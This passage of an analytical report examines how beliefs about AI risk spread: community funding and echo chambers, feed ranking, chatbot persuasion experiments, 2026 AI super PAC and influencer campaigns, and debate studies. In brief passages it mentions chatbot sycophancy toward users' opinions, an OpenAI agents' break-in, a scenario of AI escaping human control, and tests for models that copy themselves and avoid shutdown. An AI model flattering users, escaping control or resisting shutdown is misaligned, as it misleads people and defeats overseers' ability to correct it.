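Funding can produce agreement without anyone demanding it. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest funder of AI safety work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance it. A researcher who concludes that the risk is tiny loses her main reason for staying in the field, and probably her next grant. Once she leaves, surveys of people who work on AI risk no longer include her view.

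Answers to the survey before the 2026 meeting ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. This spread counts against the strong version of the charge, that everyone is copying Yudkowsky. He thinks catastrophe is close to certain on the present course, so copied answers would cluster near the top. No one answered below 5%, but that looks more like a result of who attends than of copying, since people who consider the risk negligible are unlikely to come.

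Deference can also be reasonable. Nguyen accepts David Coady and Jennifer Lackey's argument that agreement still counts as evidence when people have good reasons for choosing whom to trust, as when scientists in other fields rely on climate specialists. Climate specialists, however, have tested many of their predictions against measurements. The leading figures in AI safety have made some good predictions about AI progress, but they have no comparable record on catastrophe.

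### What the safety communities reply

Members point out that they took AI progress seriously when most people did not. They were discussing superintelligence in 2009, when many researchers considered it too remote to worry about, and that dismissal now looks complacent. This supports their judgement about the speed of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, because AI could advance quickly without causing it.

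They also publish forecasts that could be shown to be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, compares a public survey's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The AI Futures Project had forecast that AI could soon automate AI research, so the results could count against its view.

Published forecasts do not always provide independent support for a community's views. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that effective altruists and LessWrong users, many of whom expect human-level AI soon, are heavy users of the forecasting site Metaculus. A journalist who reads a prediction on LessWrong and confirms it on Metaculus may be relying on some of the same people both times.

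A recent example of a response to criticism comes from the Effective Altruism Forum. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, reported that its panel gave a 28% chance to slow AI progress by 2030. Critics on the forum noticed that the institute had instead asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for events. That share can differ widely from the scenario's probability. If every expert were certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it as slow, the reported chance of slow progress could be 25% even though nobody thought it would happen. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then changed the wording of its report.

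In 2022 the movement's leaders also offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism. However, insiders judged the entries and may have preferred objections that were easy to accept. People also find it much easier to correct a survey report than to give up a belief that has shaped their careers. The communities seem good at fixing errors of detail, but there is less evidence that criticism changes their central beliefs.

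### Accelerationists and sceptics by the same standard

Accelerationists constantly argue with opponents on X, so they are not in much of a bubble. They come closer to an echo chamber when they treat worry about AI as a sign of bad character. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names for a long demoralisation campaign against technology. A reader who accepts this has a reason to dismiss safety researchers before hearing them. The ban at r/accelerate comes closer still to Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber, because it makes agreement a condition of membership.

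Many prominent accelerationists invest in or run AI companies and would lose money if governments slowed development. They were right to expect rapid progress, but few publish a probability of catastrophe or say what would change their minds.

Sceptics of AI risk have less in common with one another. The linguist Emily Bender co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together word patterns without understanding them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that such models can reach general intelligence, but wants them regulated. He publishes yearly predictions and makes public bets, so he meets the forecasting standard better than most of his allies. Other sceptics predicted that progress would soon stall and have been slow to admit that it did not.

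Some sceptics also discredit their opponents in advance. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements, including rationalism and effective altruism, whose ideas they trace to eugenics. A movement's history may help explain its priorities, but it can't show whether future AI systems will be controllable. Safety advocates make the same mistake when they dismiss every unworried AI researcher as paid to be optimistic, since someone's record is a better reason to distrust them than their conclusion.

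No study seems to have compared these communities directly, so any ranking depends on their stated rules and best-known members. On that evidence, the safety communities are better at publishing forecasts and answering critics, but they are no more financially independent.

### How a community's ideas reach everyone else

Journalists pick up vocabulary as well as stories from online communities. By late 2023 the New York Times had explained p(doom) to its readers, and interviewers now ask company heads for theirs. Journalists usually leave out the conditions attached to an estimate. For example, someone who writes on LessWrong that the risk is 30% if companies develop AI without new safeguards may appear in a headline as a researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die.

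Podcasts give speakers more time to explain their views. Yudkowsky and Verdon both appeared on Lex Fridman's popular show in 2023, and each could speak for hours to people who had never visited their communities. But listeners usually hear one guest at a time, without the critical comments that would appear under a forum post.

Books and long reports reach people who distrust forums. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed ideas he shared with Yudkowsky, and Elon Musk recommended the book to his followers. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

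Community members who move into government bring their views with them. Paul Christiano used these communities to publish much of his early work on controlling AI, and in 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. David Sacks went from hosting a technology podcast to advising President Trump on AI. Such officials can turn a community's beliefs into policy without first persuading the public.

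Chatbots may also spread the ideas of online communities. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) examined two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude about consciousness and the end of the world. He opened one with a prompt posted on LessWrong. They traced the model's imagery to sources that included scripture, science fiction and posts from little-known online communities. Someone who has never heard of those communities could therefore encounter their ideas in a chatbot's answer, with no sign of where they came from.

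## How feeds, chatbots and paid campaigns select what people see

Few people visit LessWrong or r/accelerate, but many see posts, videos and chatbot answers that repeat ideas from such forums. What they see depends partly on the software that ranks their feeds, the companies that build chatbots, and the groups that pay to spread a message. Researchers have studied these influences mostly on subjects other than AI, so some of the conclusions below are inferences from studies of elections, feelings about political parties, and British policy debates.

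### How a feed chooses its posts

When a user opens a social media app, software collects a large set of candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts appealed to similar users. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or hide each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Whatever the user does next becomes data for later predictions.

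In 2023 Twitter, now X, published the weights it was using to rank posts. The table applies three of them to two imaginary posts about the break-in by OpenAI's agents, using invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Careful summary of the break-in | "We will all be dead in five years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Total score | | 0.098 | 0.425 |

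The alarming post scores more than four times as high, even though fewer people like it, because it starts arguments. A reply calling it nonsense adds as much to its score as a terrified one. But hostile reactions could also lower a post's score, since a request to see less of such content had a weight of −74. If one user in 200 made that request, the alarming post's score would fall to about 0.055, below the summary's. X has since rebuilt its system, so nobody can use these weights to work out which posts about AI do best today.

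In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured anger by comparing users' ranked feeds with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62% in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological ones, and users didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking picked. The ranking probably also boosts angry posts about AI, whether they accuse companies of recklessness or mock "doomers", but the study didn't examine posts about AI separately.

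### What happened when researchers changed the ranking

In three field experiments, researchers changed what users saw in their feeds and then measured their political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the first with Meta, Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran the second, and Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran the third, using a browser extension that reordered posts on X without the company's help.

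| Platform and year | Participants | What changed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 23,391 and 21,373 | Newest posts first, for three months | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
| X, 2023 | 4,965 | Ranked or chronological feed, for seven weeks | Turning ranking on moved some opinions to the right, while turning it off had no comparable effect |
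| X, 2024 | 1,256 | More or fewer hostile partisan posts, for ten days | Feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 points out of 100 |

None of the three studies measured beliefs about AI risk. The 2023 experiment is probably the best guide to how a feed might affect them, because users' political priorities and opinions changed but their party loyalty did not. Users who switched to the ranked feed became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and their views of the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump also shifted. Most people's views on AI are newer and less settled than their party loyalty, so a feed could plausibly change those views too.

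That experiment also suggests why turning ranking off had so little effect. While ranking was on, users started following conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so their chronological feeds still included those activists' posts. Someone who started following AI accounts after seeing one alarming post might likewise keep seeing warnings for years.

The Meta result is weaker evidence that ranking is harmless than it first appears. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its normal ranking around the 2020 election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group may have seen less misinformation than usual. All three experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they can't show what happens when ranking rewards an alarming style for years and politicians, journalists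 and campaigners learn to write that way.

A high view count is also poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. A view on X can last a second, and one person can account for several. A month later, the share of Americans who thought AI could get out of control was no higher than it had been in August 2025.

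### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes the message itself and can answer a person's objections. The most thorough test of how well this persuades people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

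In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

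| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods.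 Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were wrong.

This last result could matter a good deal for AI risk, where users can't easily check most of the claims on either side. But the experiment measured agreement with policies, so it doesn't show how far a chatbot could move someone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

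The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who replied when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting 1.9 points from one conversation is still impressive, and people who talk to a chatbot every week might get the argument many times. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade and paid participants to listen. Few people outside a study would spend 15 minutes with a chatbot that kept arguing for a policy.

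### What chatbots tell people about AI

Researchers know much less about what chatbots tell people who ask whether AI will kill everyone, and whether the answers change their minds. Shanahan's two conversations with Claude can't represent ordinary use. Chatbots tend to agree with the opinions users express, which is known as sycophancy, so the same model could confirm one user's fears about AI and another's scorn for such fears.

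The companies that make chatbots have a stake in what their models say about AI risk. They could gain from a model that reassures customers, makes their own safety work seem necessary, or recommends the regulation they prefer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These incentives and this warning are not evidence that any company has done so on AI risk. A model's answers might also lean one way because of its training text, without anyone intending it.

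Even honest chatbot answers could make public opinion less diverse if millions of people get them from the same few models. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI may affect people's ability to form accurate beliefs, argues that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more uniform. If a popular model is wrong about the size of the risk from advanced AI, its users will tend to share the error.

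Testing this would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask each major chatbot the same question about extinction in calm, worried and mocking tones, and compare the answers. They could then randomly assign people to discuss either AI risk or another topic with one of the chatbots, and ask for their estimates of the risk that day and again six months later. The chatbot companies should not run the only such study, since they would be evaluating their own products.

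### Where the campaign money came from

In the 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The figures below come from Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

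| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that leave developers more freedom | Stricter safety rules |
| Main known backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Arm that targets Democratic voters | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
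| Arm that targets Republican voters | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

Neither network's money is easy to trace. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, though Anthropic has disclosed giving it $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending that money on elections. But Public First Action also funds the network's super PACs, and a donation restricted this way can free other money for campaigning.

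Each side's publicity also leaves out an awkward fact. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that Public First Action described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was a company worth $380 billion. Build American AI, a non-profit that Leading the Future funds, boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. By March 2026 it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking people to sign up to help America "beat China", or about a dollar per name if the adverts produced the whole list. The people on it may well agree with the message, but a lawmaker who mistook the list for a spontaneous movement would overestimate how strongly voters felt.

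### Adverts that don't mention AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns funded by the two networks and found that the adverts often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded a video in Utah praising a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another in Texas calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First funded similar pairs, including adverts for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas that took opposite views of Trump.

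A voter who saw one of these videos learned nothing about AI risk and probably did not know that an AI company's president or a rival AI company had helped pay for it. The networks were trying to influence who writes the rules on AI, and they used whatever message suited each district. The total spending is therefore a very poor measure of how much anyone spent on changing public opinion about AI. It also makes little sense to treat a candidate's win as a win for one side's view of the danger if the adverts never mentioned the danger.

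### Paid influencers on the industry side

Influencers are more likely to talk about AI itself. In May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying social media creators. A marketing agency had offered a deal to Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who wrote the story. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, lifestyle creators first praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity, and agencies later offered money for videos about the threat from China. Obsolete reports a price of $5,000 per TikTok video.

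A suggested script had the creator say she had just learned how hard China was trying to overtake America in AI, which might cost Americans their jobs and expose her children's data. Some creators refused. One Instagram post was labelled as an ad without naming the sponsor, but it now credits Build American AI, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. OpenAI and the software company Palantir denied funding the campaign.

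The script makes the race with China the main issue rather than claiming that AI is safe, which gives even people worried about AI a reason to oppose a pause.

Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic on 16 November 2026, describes a larger operation. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI safety and monitors the industry. Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely been paid" to promote a series of articles over more than a year. He found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, some attacked "AI doomers", and only three took a cautious view of AI.

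The evidence connecting the influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups, comes mainly from the links they shared. Dowdell found that their shortened links passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. In 2021, links from another web address had also passed through mycreator.studio, and WIRED identified that address in 2022 as Urban Legend's. Many of the influencers' links also ended in a tag naming "urban_legend". An archived copy of the firm's terms describes the payments, and one influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links advertised the chance to become a "paid influencer" with Urban Legend.

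This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the links and reasonable evidence that it paid for many of the posts, but much weaker evidence about who hired the firm. One post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, and other campaigns had connections to a group linked to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Cybernews acknowledges in *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* that there is no conclusive link to Nvidia, though the headline drops the word "likely". Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites that had carried promoted articles did not respond. Cybernews also reports that a new tracking address appeared after the Midas Project contacted the firm. The firm may have been trying to hide, or protecting its system from further scrutiny.

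The campaign's reach is also hard to estimate. Cybernews reports that the influencers who backed chip sales to China have a combined 14 million followers, but many people follow several of them, and X shows most posts to only some of an account's followers. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* mentions more than 8,000 posts with the tracking links, but most of those posts had nothing to do with AI.

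*A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by the journalist Lorenz and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston, connects Build American AI to two X accounts that argued with each other. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn the world. Both began posting about AI on the same day, around the time Build American AI started campaigning in public, which is suggestive but would not prove a connection on its own. The second account posted violent imagery, according to Obsolete. If the industry's side did run that account, it gave readers a false picture of people who worry about AI, which could make readers less willing to listen to those who really are worried.

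### Why viewers often aren't told

The US Federal Trade Commission's guidance to label paid posts covers commercial products but not political partnerships, according to *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026). The Federal Election Commission's rules on naming who paid for an advert usually don't cover influencers either. TikTok bans paid political content, but creators can get round the ban by not mentioning the payment.

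Paid creators may still believe what they say. Linzer and colleagues also point out that viewers now regularly accuse unpaid creators of having been bought. This gives people on either side of the AI debate an easy way to dismiss an argument without answering it, much as Sacks and his co-hosts did with the September warnings.

### Creators and adverts that safety groups pay for

AI safety groups also pay people to spread their views. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funds creators who make content on the subject. ControlAI, another campaign group, has sponsored videos by YouTubers. Coefficient Giving has funded Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about AI risk.

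Viewers of these videos, like viewers of the industry's, should be able to find out who paid, whether the sponsor approved the script, and whether the creator would have lost the money by concluding that the risk is small. An announcement that a campaign group sponsored a video tells viewers only who paid, and only in part, because it doesn't reveal who funds the group. Funders may also choose creators who are already worried. Those creators' opinions are sincere, but funders still decide which of them get an audience. Someone who hears the same warning on three channels may not realise that one donor paid for all three.

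Safety groups' videos usually discuss catastrophe directly, unlike most super PAC adverts, so if any paid campaign has changed people's estimates of extinction risk, these videos are among the more likely to have done so. But supporters tend to judge them by their audience. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared AI safety channels by the minutes people watched per dollar, adjusted for their own ratings of the audience and the message. This is a sensible way to compare the price of attention, but it doesn't measure whether viewers changed their minds.

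The published investigations make the industry's side look considerably more deceptive, and it may be, but the Midas Project supports safety rules and was looking for industry misconduct. A pro-industry group could use the same methods to search safety campaigners' links for hidden payments. Until somebody does, the number of exposed campaigns on each side partly depends on who has investigated each side.

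### What voters say about AI money

Data for Progress, a polling firm, and Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio before the election. About 85% were very or somewhat concerned about AI companies and executives spending money to influence the election, according to Common Dreams, compared with 72% who were concerned about spending by AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. Roughly three-quarters, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI company's super PAC. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

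Guardrails Action campaigns for strict regulation of AI and belongs to Guardrails Alliance, a PAC that opposes the industry's spending, so it wanted candidates to believe that taking AI money would lose them votes. The pollster also told people about the money, whereas a real voter may see only a video about MAGA. And people can easily say that a fact would change their vote when it is the only one the pollster has mentioned. The poll is good evidence that voters disapprove of AI money, but it can't show how many would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked.

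The dislike extends beyond AI. In a July Rainey Center survey that Linzer and colleagues cite, 48% of respondents said campaigns shouldn't be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if they disclose the payments.

### What the spending changed

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, according to NDTV Profit. These win rates are very weak evidence of persuasion, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Easy races also inflated the 92% success rate claimed by Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

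*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's network lost its biggest general-election bet. Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees on the AI industry's side had spent a combined $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

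Election results elsewhere in the country weaken this interpretation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe a national swing that also brought Democrats victories in Texas. Republicans with no AI money lost too, as did several Republicans backed by Public First. The adverts may have helped Graham a little but not enough for her to win, or hurt her, or had no effect. To find out which, researchers would need to compare her with similar Republicans in similar states who had no help from the industry.

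Experiments on other elections suggest that any effect was small. In 2020 Alexander Coppock and colleagues published 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign or a control advert. On average, an advert changed support for a candidate by about 0.7 percentage points. Adverts for little-known candidates in primaries may have a larger effect, because voters know less about them. Leading the Future gave this as its reason for concentrating on primaries, according to UA.News.

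The most expensive primary doesn't clearly show that campaign spending changes results. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First had spent almost twice as much, $15 million, to help him. Bores later claimed that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. If he is right, this was agenda-setting, and a surprising result for Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation. But Bores is not a neutral judge, and nobody seems to have surveyed the district's voters before and after the spending.

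The networks then largely withdrew from competitive races. Sledge calculated from federal records that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A campaign finance researcher he interviewed thought the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared for its jobs. The records would look much the same if the networks were saving their money for safe winners, so the withdrawal is only suggestive evidence of a backlash.

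Public opinion didn't become friendlier to AI during this period. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports another exit poll result, in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question didn't separate AI from data centres, whose noise may also concern voters, and voters aren't very good at identifying what decided their vote. The spending also wasn't a proper test of whether advertising can reassure people about AI, since more than half of it came from the side that wants stricter rules, and many of the adverts were about something else.

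Campaign money can also influence politicians without persuading any voters. A lawmaker who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, whatever her constituents think. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that the purpose of Leading the Future was this kind of intimidation. Brockman backed out of donating another $25 million to Leading the Future in September, but the group has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

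## What contact with opposing views does to belief and tolerance

Cross-cutting exposure is contact with people or messages that contradict one's own view. It can change a person's beliefs, understanding of the other side, or tolerance of it, and any of these can change without the other two. Suppose Dana, the school office worker who worries about AI, shares a car to work with a man who thinks the danger is hype. After a few months, she might lower her estimate of the risk. She might keep her estimate but learn to explain his reasons in a way he would accept. Or she might still find his reasons poor but become more willing to let people like him express their views.

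### Friends who disagree and strangers who disagree

For *Cross-cutting Social Networks* (2002), the political scientist Diana Mutz used a national survey in which people described those they talked about politics with. People who heard more disagreement in these conversations knew more of the reasons for opposing views, and they also tended to be more tolerant. Researchers usually measure tolerance by asking people which group they like least and whether they would let its members hold a rally or give a public speech. Mutz thought contact could increase tolerance both by showing people that their opponents have reasons and by making them fond of someone on the other side, which makes it harder to want everyone on that side silenced.

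A survey can't show whether disagreement makes people tolerant or tolerant people keep friends who disagree with them. Mutz therefore added a laboratory experiment that randomly exposed participants to views that matched or contradicted their own. Contradictory views raised tolerance mainly among people good at seeing things from someone else's perspective. This is evidence that exposure to disagreement can increase tolerance, though we shouldn't expect it to do so in everyone.

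In related research, Mutz found that people with politically mixed acquaintances took less part in politics, perhaps because they felt torn or wanted to avoid quarrels with friends. If the same is true of AI, the members of a protest group who best understand its opponents may be the least likely to turn up to protests. Mutz (2025) argues in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* that Americans still talk about politics with people they disagree with.

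The best-known experiment on social media had a less encouraging result. In late 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered $11 to a random selection of these users to follow an automated account for a month. Participants didn't know in advance what the account would post. Each day it reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, news outlets and campaign groups on the other side.

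Participants responded to ten policy statements before and after, and their answers were scored on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't. For the 53 who followed the account closely enough to answer every weekly question about it, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

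Mutz and Bail measured different things, so their findings are compatible. Bail measured opinions on policy, and a Republican can become more conservative while remaining just as willing to let liberals hold a rally. The contact also differed, because Mutz's respondents talked with people they knew, who could listen, concede a point and change the subject, while Bail's participants received posts from prominent strangers who weren't talking to them. Bail and colleagues point out that such prominent people are more polarized than ordinary voters, and that resentment of elites may have contributed to the backlash. They could not identify the cause of the backlash, and they warn against assuming that opposing views will have this effect everywhere.

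Other online experiments suggest that the backlash is not a general rule. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail's result with economist Ro'ee Levy's two-month Facebook experiment, in which people who saw news from outlets on the other side came to dislike the opposing party somewhat less, though Levy found no sign that their political opinions changed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a larger test during the 2020 election, in which researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more from opposing sources and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes, including dislike of the other party, detectably changed.

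Face-to-face contact doesn't reliably help either. In 2022 Erik Santoro and David Broockman published experiments in which Democrats and Republicans talked in pairs over video. People who described their perfect day to each other felt much warmer towards the other party afterwards, although most of the warmth had gone three months later. People who discussed their disagreements felt no warmer. The results favour Mutz's second explanation, that people become more generous because they like someone, over the idea that hearing the arguments is enough.

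None of these studies was about AI, but they suggest that Dana would gain more from talking with the man in the car than from following a dozen accelerationists on X. They also suggest that talking with him about their children may do as much for her tolerance as talking about AI.

### Eight weeks of organised argument about AI

The most thorough test of how disagreement affects beliefs about AI risk took place in April and May 2023. The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which specialists and skilled generalists disagreed widely about the risk of extinction and hardly persuaded each other. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly, so the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement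 on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

The study involved 22 people, 11 sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events over a year or two, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Both groups read, wrote out their reasoning, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls with a member of the other side every two weeks. The sceptics also questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

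| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 (and 1 who corrected a typing error) | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the concerned group's and the sceptics' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Not all of this change came from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would have noticed anyway.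 The sceptics' mean and median moved in opposite directions, so it's unclear whether they moved towards the concerned group at all.

The two sides did seem to understand each other's arguments. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case rests on theory. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought controlling AI was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make companies careless. But the researchers judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't.

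The two groups got on fairly well and mostly managed to work together for two months, although their risk estimates differed by a factor of hundreds. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not. Moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative, and the institute had chosen people it expected to be cooperative, so the public might behave worse.

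### Why the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk for 2100. For example, suppose someone whose estimate is 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery by 2030. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if the discovery happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of those two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is her current 25%, as Bayes' rule requires.

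Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. This is partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technology or an AI that harmfully sought power.

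The sides agreed on more than their headline estimates imply. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed over how soon after that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. When the question was widened to cover the next thousand years and include outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much, but not all, of the disagreement was therefore about timing and whether anyone would survive. The groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were still 32% and 1%, respectively.

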